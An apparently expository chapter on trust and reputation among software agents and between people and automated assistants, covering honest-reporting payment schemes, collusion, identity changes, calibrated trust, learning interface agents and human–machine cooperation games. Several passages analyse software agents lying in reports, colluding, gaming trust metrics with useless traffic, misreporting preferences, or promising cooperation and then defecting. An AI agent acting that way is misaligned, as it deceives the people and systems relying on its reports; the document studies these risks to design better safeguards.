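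Jurca and Faltings argue in *Towards Incentive-Compatible Reputation Management* that competing software agents have further reasons to withhold or falsify reports. Any true report helps a competitor. Praising another agent lowers the reporter's own standing by comparison, and falsely criticising it raises that standing.

Jurca and Faltings worked out what different kinds of liar do to a reputation that averages everyone's reports. The table applies their formulas to one agent that cooperates 90 per cent of the time and another that cooperates 20 per cent of the time:

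| What the liars report | Good agent, 30% liars | Bad agent, 30% liars | Good agent, 60% liars | Bad agent, 60% liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite of the truth | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Always bad conduct | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Good or bad at random | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.38 |

Once more than half the reports are the opposite of the truth, the bad agent looks better than the good one. Liars who give everyone bad reports don't change the ranking, so an agent can still pick the better partner. But if it only deals with partners that score above 0.5, it will stop dealing with anybody.

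### Payment for honest reports

Jurca and Faltings proposed a payment scheme to make honest reporting profitable. Broker agents sell reputation information and buy reports. An agent may sell a report about a partner only if it has already bought information about that partner. The brokers pay for the report only if it matches the next one that another agent files about the same partner.

If a partner cooperates with probability p, it behaves the same way twice in a row with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is never below one half, and for p = 0.9 it is 0.82. If the next reporter is truthful, a truthful reporter therefore gets paid 82 per cent of the time, and one that always reports the opposite gets paid 18 per cent of the time.

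One simulation had 10,000 trading agents and ten brokers. In each round, two agents could invest jointly, and either could cheat by contributing nothing and still taking half the proceeds. Cooperative agents became richer than cheats, and agents that used reputation information became richer than those that ignored it. When 1 per cent of the agents lied in their reports, the liars became poorer than the truthful agents.

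However, the payment rule has a weakness that these tests did not expose. Suppose an agent has bought information showing that its partner usually cooperates, and the partner then cheats it. A truthful report will probably not match the next one. If the partner cooperates with probability p = 0.9, an agent that always reports cooperation gets paid 90 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for an agent that tells the truth. Always reporting cooperation is also the better strategy for any other p between 0.5 and 1, and agents in the simulated market were meant to do business only with partners above 0.5. Jurca and Faltings did not analyse liars that always report cooperation.

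Their argument for honesty assumes that the partner will behave the same way next time. That is reasonable for a hotel that has closed a wing and will disappoint the next guest too, but wrong for one that loses one booking in ten by accident. The rule also assumes that most agents already report truthfully. Ramchurn and colleagues note that it fails if most agents lie or agree on a false report in advance.

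Ramchurn and colleagues describe another scheme, Goodwill Hunting, which Chrysanthos Dellarocas proposed in 2002. It gives buyers rebates on later purchases in return for their ratings. If a seller's past goods were worse than claimed, the system advertises the seller's next goods at a lower quality than the seller states, which gives sellers a reason to describe their goods accurately. The analysis assumes that each product has only one seller and that a buyer meets each seller only once, so it does not cover a seller whose rivals pay for bad ratings.

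### Collusion

Agents can also improve each other's reputations. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, partly because they had rated each other favourably. The buyer became suspicious just before completing the purchase.

Zacharia and Maes wanted fake transactions to be expensive. If a marketplace charges 1 pound per sale, two accomplices can stage 100 sales for 100 pounds and give the seller a score of 0.99. A fraud worth 5,000 pounds would easily cover that. Raising the fee to 50 pounds would make the scheme unprofitable, but it would also stop most honest sales.

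Giving less weight to raters with a poor reputation, as Sporas does, stops known cheats from helping their friends. It is less useful against a ring whose members have all given each other good ratings. Histos handles such a ring better, because it ignores the ring's ratings unless someone the traveller trusts is connected to it. But a traveller new to the community has no trusted raters. The ring can also connect itself to the people a traveller trusts by serving a few of them honestly.

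Ramchurn and colleagues describe simulations by Sen and Partha Sarathi Dutta in which colluding liars did well when there were few interactions and many agents that always cooperated. Agents that returned favours did better in the other conditions Sen and Dutta tried. In 2004, Ramchurn and colleagues still listed collusion and strategic lying among the unsolved problems.

### Small honest deals before a large fraud

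The art sellers had also made honest sales first. Jøsang and Ismail call reputation an asset that its owner can cash in through a single profitable fraud. Their model lets a marketplace weight each outcome by the value of the deal. A seller with 50 honest sales at 10 pounds each scores 0.98 if all outcomes count equally. If an outcome counts 1 for every 1,000 pounds, the 50 sales add up to 0.5, and the seller scores only 0.6.

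Weighting reports by the value of the deal makes a good reputation slower to build, but it is still not safe to rely on. Five honest sales at 1,000 pounds each raise a seller's score to 0.86 and probably earn him a profit. He can then take 5,000 pounds for a painting that does not exist. The weighting also gives more influence to a false report about an expensive deal.

The beta model predicts the next outcome from past ones, as if the seller behaved the same way whatever was at stake. If the seller would gain more by cheating on a large deal than he would lose in future business, a good score offers little protection, and the buyer should use escrow or pay in instalments.

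A partner may even manipulate the behavior that earns it trust. Ramchurn and colleagues describe a simulated market for telephone capacity, built by Mark Witkowski and colleagues, in which suppliers trusted customers more if they used all the capacity they had requested. A customer that had requested too much could keep the suppliers' trust by filling the line with useless traffic.

### A new name

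A cheat can abandon a bad record by coming back under a new name. In the beta model, a seller with two good outcomes and eight bad ones has a score of 0.25, and a new name would raise it to 0.5. Jøsang and Ismail assumed that agents cannot change identity. Jurca and Faltings gave every agent a perfect reputation at the start, so a cheat could regain one by leaving and rejoining if the market allowed it.

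Sporas removes the advantage of taking a new name by giving newcomers a low reputation. The beta model could do the same by starting every newcomer with one good outcome and nine bad ones. The seller with two good outcomes and eight bad ones would then have a score of 3 ÷ 20 = 0.15, and taking a new name would lower it to 0.1.

This defence makes it harder for honest newcomers to build a reputation. A seller needs three good outcomes to reach a score of 0.8 from the usual starting point, but 35 from the stricter one, and few buyers will want to be among the first. Zacharia and Maes listed fair treatment of newcomers among the requirements for a good reputation system, so with Sporas they gave up one of their aims to pursue another.

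The alternative is to make identities expensive, for example by charging a registration fee or requiring proof of who owns the agent. If a hotel saves 50 pounds by breaking one booking, it has no reason to pay 60 pounds to register under a new name. But if it can cheat ten guests before its reputation collapses, the fee has to exceed 500 pounds. Proof of ownership works only if owners cannot cheaply set up new companies.

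### Trust records for present agents

Researchers are still comparing the same sources of evidence. *Trust-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents in the Iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Babashov and Gini, 2026) compares agents that learn by trial and error and estimate trust in different ways. Some use only their own experience, some add discounted reports from witnesses, some rely on hearsay alone, and some infer what type of opponent they face. The study also includes malicious reporting.

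The language models in *Trust Between AI Agents* judged their partners from dealings within their own team, but an agent that hires an unfamiliar program would need records kept by other organisations.

Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, of the telecommunications company Ericsson, propose a shared format for such records in *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026). They consider mobile networks in which an AI agent from one supplier uses software tools from another. In their example, a tool recommends the tilt and power of antennas. After a faulty model update, its recommendations drift from what the network operator has approved. The tool's supplier notices and restricts it within its own systems, but the other company's agent receives no warning and keeps following its recommendations.

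Under the proposal, every supplier would publish the trust status of its tools in a standard form and notify users of any change. Five suppliers would need five implementations of the standard instead of ten separate agreements between pairs. A restricted tool would have to go through a period of monitoring before it could regain full trust. When one tool lost trust, the tools that depend on it would lose some too, with the loss shrinking at each step along the chain of dependence until it died out. The system would also trace which network settings the tool had influenced while it was unreliable, so that engineers could review them.

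Sharma and colleagues tested this in simulation and found that warnings cut the time a fault spread unnoticed from hours to almost nothing. That result depends on the supplier detecting the fault and announcing it promptly. But a supplier that expects to lose customers by admitting a fault has the same reason to stay silent as the agents Jurca and Faltings described, so standardising the reports, as the proposal does, is not enough to make them honest.

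The antenna tool also shows why identity checks are not enough, since its name, owner and permissions were the same before and after the update. Similarly, a certificate can prove which hotel is making an offer but not whether the hotel will hold the room. Abdul-Rahman and Hailes had already argued in *Using Recommendations for Managing Trust in Distributed Systems* that traditional network security was incomplete and that users needed a way to assess trust for themselves.

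### Replaced and copied models

Past conduct predicts future conduct only to the extent that its causes stay the same. This is a problem for judging hotels, which can change managers, and more so for judging agents, whose owners can replace the underlying model overnight and keep the name. An agent's score of 0.89, based on 90 good outcomes and 10 bad ones, may therefore describe a model that is no longer in use.

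One response is to keep the old record but reduce its weight when the model changes. If the travel program cuts both counts to a tenth, the score falls only to 0.83, but it now rests on the equivalent of ten outcomes instead of 100, so a few failures will lower it quickly. Discarding the record would go too far if the same owner still chooses and tests the models. However, the program can only make this adjustment if it knows about the replacement, and an owner could build a good record with an expensive model and then quietly switch to a cheaper one.

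When many agents run on the same model, the conduct of one is evidence about the others, which gives some basis for judging a new agent before it has a record of its own. But a good record does not carry over to an agent that runs on the same model with different instructions, because instructions can matter a lot, as they did in the tournament by Vaccaro and colleagues. Copies may also share faults, so a thousand successful routine bookings may not test the kind of request that makes them all fail.

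Copies are poor independent witnesses for the same reason. Two agents that run on one model may misjudge a hotel in the same way, and the beta model would count this as two bad outcomes. Under Jurca and Faltings's rule, the brokers would even pay for these mistaken reports, because they match. Creating another copy also takes little effort, which makes it easier to stage fake sales or return under a new name. A useful record would therefore have to list the model version, the instructions, the tools and the owner as well as the outcomes, and some owners will not want to disclose all this.

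## When people trust a software assistant

The travel program in the earlier examples evaluates hotels, but the traveller also has to decide how much to leave to the program. Before software assistants were common, psychologists and engineers had studied this kind of decision in factories and cockpits, where people supervise automatic machinery. In 1987 the psychologist Bonnie Muir proposed using theories of trust between people to explain how operators come to rely on machines.

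### Operators and automatic controllers

Muir adapted an account of trust in close relationships in which people rely first on how consistently a partner has behaved, then on a belief that the partner is dependable, and finally on faith. Muir argued that trust in automation develops in similar stages.

John Lee and Neville Moray studied trust with a simulated pasteurisation plant, which heats a liquid to kill germs. Operators could run the plant by hand or leave parts of it to three automatic controllers. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments in which operators rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

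When a controller developed a fault, trust fell and recovered over several trials. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review of the field, describe the effect as exponential, meaning that it is largest immediately after the fault and then fades. Suppose an operator's trust is 10 out of 10, and after each trial it moves halfway towards the level that the controller's latest performance deserves. If the controller performs at level 2 for one trial and then works perfectly, trust goes from 10 to 6, then to 8, 9 and 9.5. If the fault persists, trust goes to 6, 4 and 3. Lee and Moray found that when a fault lasted, trust stopped falling once operators understood the fault and learned to work around it.

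Who controlled the plant depended on more than trust. In Lee's second experiment, a statistical model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in the use of the three controllers. The model also worked in a third experiment with different faults. The percentages are high for human behavior, but they reflect the combined effect of all three factors. The individual biases matched operators' general attitudes towards automation, so part of the result reflects attitudes they already held before running the plant.

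Researchers often summarise the finding as a rule that operators choose automatic control when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence. The rule describes a tendency, and Pak, Rovira and colleagues (2016) word it more carefully in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, where they write that people whose self-confidence exceeds their trust will "often" do without the automation.

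Operators also switched to manual control more readily than to automatic control. *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) reports that operators changed to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible, but very few changed to automatic control when a disturbance impaired their manual control. Operators stayed in manual control even when this led to a catastrophic failure.

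One possible reason is that people learn little about a controller they aren't using. Suppose the operator in the example above has a self-confidence of 7. After the one-trial fault, trust drops to 6, so the operator takes over. The automatic pump is soon working perfectly again, but the operator can't see this, and trust stays at 6. Lee and See suggest this as a reason why trust did not fully recover when the automation improved. For the same reason, a small initial difference in trust can have lasting effects. If two people have a self-confidence of 6, the one who starts with a trust of 6.5 will use a good controller and come to trust it more, while the one who starts with 5.5 may never try it.

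In 1996 Muir and Moray found evidence against Muir's order of stages, with faith mattering early on and predictability later. Lee and See attribute this to new operators having read what the machine is for before they have seen it work. However, FORRT's register of replications, in its entry on *Trust in automation. Part II*, lists one attempt to repeat the experiments, by Jieun Lee and colleagues in 2021, and records it as failed because the patterns in the data did not match.

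People treat a machine somewhat differently from a colleague. Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues (2000) told some operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant that they could hand control of the pump to another person, and told others that they could hand it to an automatic controller. The same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust developed similarly in both groups and fell quickly when performance declined, but it predicted the decision to delegate more strongly when people knew they were dealing with a machine. The researchers thought that an operator might feel solely responsible for what a machine does but share responsibility with a colleague.

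### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Both kinds of mistake can be expensive. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automatic navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called relying on automation inappropriately "misuse" and rejecting what it can do "disuse".

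The aim is therefore trust that matches what the machine can do, which Lee and See call calibrated trust. Trust also has to be specific to each kind of task. Suppose a program that schedules meetings gets 95 per cent of internal meetings right, but only 65 per cent of meetings with outsiders. If there are equal numbers of each, a user who trusts the program at 0.8 for everything is right on average, but trusts it too little with internal meetings and too much with meetings with outsiders.

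This matters when the user decides what to check. Suppose a check takes 1 minute and always catches a mistake, while an unnoticed mistake costs 10 minutes. For 100 meetings, the choices compare as follows:

| What the user checks | Time spent checking | Time lost to mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 minutes | 200 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Everything | 100 minutes | 0 minutes | 100 minutes |
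| Only meetings with outsiders | 50 minutes | 25 minutes | 75 minutes |

A user whose trust in the program is 0.8 for every meeting expects to lose an average of 2 minutes on each unchecked one, and so checks them all. An advertisement that raised this user's trust to 0.95 would make the result worse, because the user would then check nothing. To get the result in the last row, the user needs to know where the program is reliable.

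### Assistants that learn by watching

Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to give users that knowledge gradually. In her widely read 1994 article, *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*, she named two problems in building a personal assistant: how it acquires the competence to help, and how its user comes to trust it.

The existing methods of building an assistant had drawbacks. Users could write the rules themselves, but they had to notice where an assistant could help, learn to express the rules and keep them up to date. An expert could instead build in knowledge about the task and the user, but this took a great deal of work, and the knowledge might be wrong for a particular person. *Intelligent Software* (1995) adds that people may find it hard to trust an agent that somebody else has instructed. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993)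 cites Ben Shneiderman's argument that an assistant which is sophisticated and independent from the start would leave its user feeling a loss of control.

Maes and her student Robyn Kozierok instead built assistants that record each situation and what the user did in it. When a new situation arises, an assistant finds the most similar ones in its memory and predicts that the user will do the same again. It can explain a prediction by showing the user those earlier cases.

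*A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992) describes a software assistant for a calendar. The assistant records 32 features of each invitation, such as details of any conflicting meeting and of the user's schedule that week. It measures the distance between two invitations by adding up the differences between their features, giving more weight to features that have correlated with particular actions in the past.

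Suppose an invitation arrives for a Friday afternoon. Among the five nearest cases in the memory, the user declined four, at distances of 2, 4, 5 and 10, and accepted one, at a distance of 4. Each case has a weight of 1 divided by its distance. Declining scores 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.05 and accepting scores 0.25, so the assistant predicts that the user will decline.

The assistant then calculates its confidence. For each action, it divides the distance to the nearest case with that action by the number of cases with that action, which gives 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 for declining and 4 ÷ 1 = 4 for accepting. It then calculates 1 − 0.5 ÷ 4 = 0.875 and multiplies this by the share of the five cases that lie within a maximum distance. All five do here, so the confidence stays at 0.875. If few stored cases are close, the confidence is low even when they all agree.

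The user sets two thresholds for the assistant's confidence. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the assistant shows its suggestion. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acts without asking and lists the action in a report that the user can read later. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the assistant would suggest declining the Friday meeting but would not decline it. Suppose the user agrees, and a nearly identical invitation arrives some weeks later. The first invitation is now in the memory, at a distance of, say, 1 from the new one, and replaces the case at a distance of 10. The confidence rises to 1 − 0.25 ÷ 4, or about 0.94, which is above the 0.9 threshold, so the assistant declines without asking.

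Users can set different thresholds for different actions, and Maes and Kozierok suggest higher ones for actions that are hard to reverse. With the figures used above, a mistake loses the user 10 minutes and a check takes 1, so acting without a check saves time on average when the agent's chance of being right exceeds 0.9. If a mistake loses 100 minutes, that chance has to exceed 0.99.

But nothing in the assistant's formula for confidence, which uses distances and counts, ensures that predictions with a confidence of 0.9 are right nine times in ten. A user who reads confidence as the probability of being right may trust the assistant too much. Kozierok and Maes therefore planned to show users a graph of past predictions, with the confidence of each and whether it was correct. The user could then set the "do-it" threshold above the confidence of most of the mistakes.

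The researchers tested seven assistants on several months of invented meeting requests for a professor, her director and her students. Each assistant's first five predictions were essentially random. After that, the assistants made far fewer mistakes, and their confidence rose for most correct predictions but stayed low for almost all wrong ones. However, the users were also simulated, with fixed preferences that the researchers had assigned. The experiment shows that an assistant can learn regular habits, but not that a real person would come to trust it or set the thresholds well.

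The design also takes time to become useful. In a 1995 interview quoted by Elon University, Maes said that trust "has to be earned, and that always takes time". Her group sped up learning by letting assistants share what they had learned, since many were finding out the same things independently.

### Meetings between assistants

Coen (1994), in *Software agents are negotiators*, called meeting scheduling the most popular application of negotiation between software agents. In Kozierok and Maes's system, the meeting organizer's assistant first asks the other assistants when their users are free. It then lists the times that suit everybody, or at least everybody essential. Each assistant rates those times from 0 to 100 by predicting how its user would respond to an invitation. It also rates the importance of the other participants on its user's behalf.

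A person's weight is the sum of the importance ratings that the others give. The assistant multiplies each person's rating of a time by that person's weight, adds up the results and chooses the time with the highest total. Suppose two of the possible times are as follows:

| | Weight | Rating of 10:00 | Rating of 15:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 120 | 40 | 70 |
| Graduate student | 60 | 70 | 40 |
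| Undergraduate | 20 | 60 | 30 |
| Weighted total | | 10,200 | 11,400 |

The meeting takes place at 15:00 because that suits the professor, although both students prefer 10:00. This procedure relies on the benevolence assumption. If the graduate student's assistant exaggerated by rating 10:00 at 100 and 15:00 at 0, the totals would be 12,000 and 9,000, and the meeting would move to 10:00. Rosenschein and Zlotkin had the same worry about invented appointments.

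The importance ratings can also make the formula rank a time higher because someone dislikes it. Each user rates the others from −100 to +100, counting himself as 0, so somebody whom all the others consider less important than themselves has a negative weight. A designer could avoid this by using only positive weights.

Kozierok and Maes twice asked the assistants to arrange a meeting for the whole group. Both times the assistants found a slot that everyone could accept. The second slot was less convenient for two people, but a check by hand confirmed that no other time would have suited everybody better. In this system, users have to trust other people's assistants as well as their own, because an assistant that misreports its user's preferences can spoil the result for everyone.

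### Control, feedback and honest expectations

The psychologist Donald Norman expected the main difficulties with agents to be social, not technical. Norman (1997), in *How Might People Interact with Agents*, an essay first published in 1994, asks for the following:

- Control: users should feel in control of what agents do for them, and agents should take no expensive step without explicit permission.
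- Feedback: users should be able to find out what an agent did, trace the sequence of its actions and undo any they object to.
- Honest expectations: an agent's appearance should not promise abilities that it lacks.
- Safety: an agent should not harm its owner's health or finances, even if it arrives from outside, for instance by mail.
- Privacy: an agent with access to letters and accounts should not pass on what it finds there.

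Norman expected people to want reports of every action at first but to find them annoying later. He therefore wanted users to be able to reduce the feedback but still have the full record available, just as people like being able to check their bank statements even though they seldom find a mistake. He also warned about the expectations that human faces and voices create. A program that recognises spoken words leads people to assume that it understands language, and a friendly face strengthens that impression. He did not think such designs were immoral if nobody was deceived, but he wanted users to have an alternative.

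Maes's assistant meets several of these requirements through its thresholds, explanations and reports, but Norman was sceptical of how it learns. He considered agents that teach themselves by watching, agents that copy a demonstration and agents that users program, and found none satisfactory. Tasks such as scheduling and payment are harder to learn than the examples suggest because they depend on events outside the agent's control.

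Norman's emphasis on how users feel also has a risk. He asked both for a technical guarantee that everything is under control and for reassurance that it is. A designer who supplies only the reassurance will produce the overtrust that Lee and See warn about. Norman thought people's lack of confidence in automation was justified, given its record of failures. He had also seen a harmless demonstration of an agent that arrived by email and asked permission to search the recipient's address book. He pointed out that such an agent could ask for one thing and do another.

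### Trust in group-work software

Trust between people also matters when they work through software. Harold Thimbleby, Marsh, Steve Jones and Andy Cockburn applied Marsh's ideas to group-work programs in 1994. Jones and Marsh (1997) described a later version of this work in *Human-Computer-Human Interaction*. They argued that designers of such programs were mostly technologists, who had good tools for technical problems but no precise language for relationships within a group. They offered Marsh's notation as that language.

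Here people do the trusting, and the program stores their trust values. Some group-work programs relied on users to behave considerately, while others imposed strict rules about who could do what. Jones and Marsh thought trust values could set limits between those extremes. For example, a shared editor might put a trusted colleague's changes straight into a document and hold a newcomer's changes for approval. Designers could also switch the limits off and use the values only to record how relationships in the group developed.

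Jones and Marsh changed the cooperation threshold to

perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence × importance).

Importance therefore no longer cancels out. Suppose a writer is deciding whether to share an unfamiliar task with a colleague, and utility is 0.8, trust 0.6, competence 0.7 and risk 0.1. If importance is 0.5, situational trust is 0.24 and the threshold is about 0.29, so the writer refuses. If importance is 0.9, situational trust rises to about 0.43 and the threshold falls to about 0.16, so the writer cooperates. The new formula also removes the negative thresholds, because competence lies between 0 and 1 and trust is no longer added to it. Two negative values can still multiply to give a positive trust, so Jones and Marsh considered using only positive numbers.

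After each joint task, the program would make the largest change to its number for a person's trust in the colleague on that task, a smaller change to the number for general trust in the colleague, and the smallest to the number for basic trust. Jones and Marsh wrote two test programs but reported no trial with a working group, so it is unknown whether the numbers would match what group members think of each other, or whether people would accept a program that calculates trust.

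### Delegation to language-model agents

Programming assistants built on language models now offer users a choice similar to the one Maes designed. Anthropic's Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and users can approve its actions one at a time or let it proceed without asking. Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that new users let the agent proceed without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent.

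That fits Maes's expectation that people delegate more as they gain experience, and Norman's that they tire of reviewing every step. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving individual actions to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators monitored controllers more often when they distrusted them, which might suggest that trusting users would intervene less. The two results need not conflict, because users who have already approved each action have less reason to interrupt.

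On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it. This is similar to how an assistant behaves when its confidence falls below the "do-it" threshold, except that the model largely decides when to ask, rather than the user.

The analysis shows what people did but not whether they were right to do it. Anthropic did not assign users to settings at random. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session, and experienced users may have given it different work than new users did. Anthropic was also studying its own product.

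Experienced programmers misjudged how AI tools affected their speed in a controlled experiment by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes how 16 programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with a random draw deciding for each task whether they could use AI tools. Beforehand, they expected the tools to cut their working time by 24 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer with the tools. Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had cut their working time by 20 per cent.

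This means that a 100-minute task took 119 minutes, but they thought it had taken 80. Lee and See's account of feedback may explain why experience did not correct the mistake. A plant operator can compare automatic with manual control by trying both on the same plant, but a programmer does each task only once, so cannot see how long it would have taken the other way.

The sample was small, the programmers were unusually familiar with their projects, and the tools dated from early 2025. METR reported in 2026 that newer tools probably did save time, but it could no longer measure the effect reliably because many programmers were unwilling to do some tasks without AI. The measured slowdown is therefore out of date. The gap between what the programmers believed and what happened still supports the older point that people can use an assistant for weeks without learning how far to rely on it, unless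 somebody shows them its record.

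## Experiments in which people and computers cooperate

A program that acts for somebody else may gain from the mistakes of the person it deals with, whereas a scheduling assistant gains nothing when its user makes a poor decision. The person may also try to exploit the program. Since the 1990s, psychologists and computer scientists have studied such encounters with games in which each side can gain or lose by the other's choice.

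### Promises to a computer

Sara Kiesler, Lee Sproull and Keith Waters reported an early experiment of this kind in *A Prisoner's Dilemma Experiment on Cooperation with People and Human-Like Computers* (1996). Participants played several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a person working with the researchers, a computer that communicated only in text, or a more human-like computer. The researchers varied whether the partner discussed the game beforehand, asked for a promise and cooperated.

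After a discussion, most participants proposed to cooperate in the first round. They kept their promises to the text-only computer as often as to a person, but less often to the more human-like computer. Overall, they broke more promises to computers than to people. Cooperation fell sharply with any partner that avoided discussion.

People therefore kept promises to machines, though less reliably. The result for the human-like computer is surprising, because one might expect people to treat a machine more like a person if it resembles one. The crude synthetic faces and voices of the 1990s may partly explain this result. But Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* that later attempts to win cooperation with human-like faces and emotional expressions also had little effect.

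*When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2022) describes a similar experiment with six rounds. The partner was either a person or an AI, and was either cooperative or not. When the partner proposed cooperation in the first round, 80 to 90 per cent of participants agreed, and more than 75 per cent kept the promise. If the partner continued to keep its promises, about 60 to 80 per cent of participants did the same throughout, whether the partner was a person or an AI.

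People may have kept these promises more out of prudence than a sense of obligation. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, a player who breaks a promise in the first of six rounds gains 2 points, but loses 2 points in each of the other five if the partner then defects. Keeping the promise is therefore sensible even for someone who feels no duty to a machine.

### A program that learned to cooperate

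In *Cooperating with machines* (2018), Crandall, Oudah and colleagues wanted a program that could cooperate with strangers in games its designers had not prepared it for. They first compared 25 existing programs in repeated games of up to 50,000 rounds. Only one, S++, was among the best by all six of their measures.

S++ chooses among a set of ready-made strategies. Some aim at a particular compromise and punish a partner that departs from it, while others protect against the worst outcome or learn from the partner's moves. The program keeps an "aspiration level", the payoff per round that it treats as achievable, and considers only strategies that might reach it. Suppose this level is 3 points and the program earns only 1 point a round for a while. If the program updates the level by giving the old value a weight of 90 per cent and the recent payoff 10 per cent, the new level is 2.8. It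 can then consider a strategy that might earn 2.9 points a round, which it had previously excluded.

S++ learned to cooperate with copies of itself but not reliably with people. When paired with a person, it reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. People did not cooperate consistently with each other either. Crandall and colleagues suspected that the players needed to talk, so they let both sides send messages before each round. Players chose the messages from a fixed list and did not have to act on them. *Cooperating with Machines* (2017), a preprint of the same study, gives the number of messages as 19.

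The extended program, S#, announces what its current strategy is about to do. It also favors strategies that fit its partner's last proposal. Across three studies, 220 people played 472 games. In the last study, 66 people played the Prisoner's Dilemma and two other repeated games with each other or with S#, without knowing which. Messages doubled the share of rounds in which both players cooperated, whether two people played each other or a person played S#. Many participants could not tell the program from a person, although it sent more threats and hostile remarks and less praise than people did.

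Two copies of S# cooperated more than any pair that included a person. Even without messages, they cooperated about as often as people who could send messages. Many people stopped cooperating after both sides had settled into it, which nearly always lowered their own payoff, and a sizeable share broke promises made in their messages. S# usually did what it announced, because its messages describe the strategy it is following. Crandall and colleagues estimate that pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if they had kept their promises and kept cooperating once both had settled into it.

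S#'s designers chose to make it honest. Someone else could use the same list of messages in a program that promises to cooperate and then defects, and people could not tell the difference from the messages alone. The study also leaves open whether people would accept the same proposals and threats from a partner they knew was a program.

### Partners who say they are programs

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, separated what a partner is from what people believe it to be. They recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with either a person or S++. The players could not exchange messages. The researchers told some participants the truth about their partner and misled the others:

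| | Participants told "human" | Participants told "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Partner was a person | 170 | 180 |
| Partner was S++ | 160 | 188 |

Participants cooperated in 46 per cent of their choices with S++ and 41 per cent with a person. The program was better at keeping cooperation going, while cooperation between people declined over the 50 rounds. But participants who believed that their partner was a program cooperated about ten percentage points less, whether or not it was one. Being told that the partner was a program made no significant difference in the first round but did by the second and third, even among people whose partners had made the same moves.

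S++ therefore lost its advantage over a human partner when people knew it was a program. By the end it did about as well as a person, but only because cooperation between people had deteriorated. The program's aspiration began at 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, and fell as people defected. It fell further when people knew they were playing with a program. A lower aspiration makes S++ less likely to attempt mutual cooperation, so people who expected little from the program could end up with a less cooperative partner.

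Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 participants that their partner was a program and that people tend to do better if they treat it like a human. The advice had essentially no effect. They discuss whether society might accept machines that hide that they are machines in return for smoother cooperation. They point out that a machine cannot ask its partner for permission to pass as human without revealing itself, so people would have to agree to the policy in advance. Such a policy would also make cooperation depend on a false belief, and people who later discovered the truth might become warier of every unseen partner, including humans.

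S++ sent no messages, so the experiment does not show whether messages can make up for the effect of telling people that their partner is a machine. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* (2021) describes an experiment with a robot that was openly a robot and used S# to choose its moves and speak to people. According to the summary by Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) in *Algorithm exploitation*, the robot and people cooperated more efficiently than people did with each other, but people still cooperated less with the robot than with other people. The researchers tested one robot in one game, so the finding may depend on that game's payoffs.

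### The trust game

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to defect, or because they are more willing to take advantage of it. An economic game published by Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe in 1995 helps separate these reasons because the players move in turn. Two strangers receive 10 dollars each. The first player may send any part of this to the second, and the researchers triple the amount sent. The second player may then return any part of the tripled sum.

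Suppose the first player sends 5 dollars, so the second receives 15 and returns 8. Both gain, because the first player ends with 5 + 8 = 13 dollars and the second with 10 + 7 = 17. If the second player returns nothing, the first ends with 5 dollars and the second with 25. A second player who cares only about money will return nothing, and a first player who foresees this will send nothing. In the original experiment, nearly all first players sent something. On average, they sent about half their money and got back slightly less than they had sent.

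The amount sent measures trust, although generosity or a taste for gambling can also raise it. The amount returned measures whether the second player honours that trust. The second player already knows what the first has done, so keeping the money cannot be a precaution against being cheated.

Karpus and colleagues used a simpler version in which each player has two choices. The first player can end the game at once, leaving both with 30 points, or pass the decision to the second. The second player can then give each of them 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. By passing, the first player gains 40 points if the second cooperates and loses 30 otherwise. By Coleman's condition, passing is worthwhile when the chance of cooperation exceeds 30/70, or about 0.43.

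### Expecting cooperation without returning it

Karpus and colleagues had 403 people play this game, half as first players and half as second players. Another 610 people played one of three games in which both sides choose at the same time. These were the Prisoner's Dilemma; Chicken, in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players; and the Stag Hunt, in which a player who defects against a cooperative partner gets 50 points instead of 100. Each participant played once, with an anonymous person or with an AI agent that the researchers described as developed to reason like humans. The agent copied choices that people had made in the same game.

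| | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
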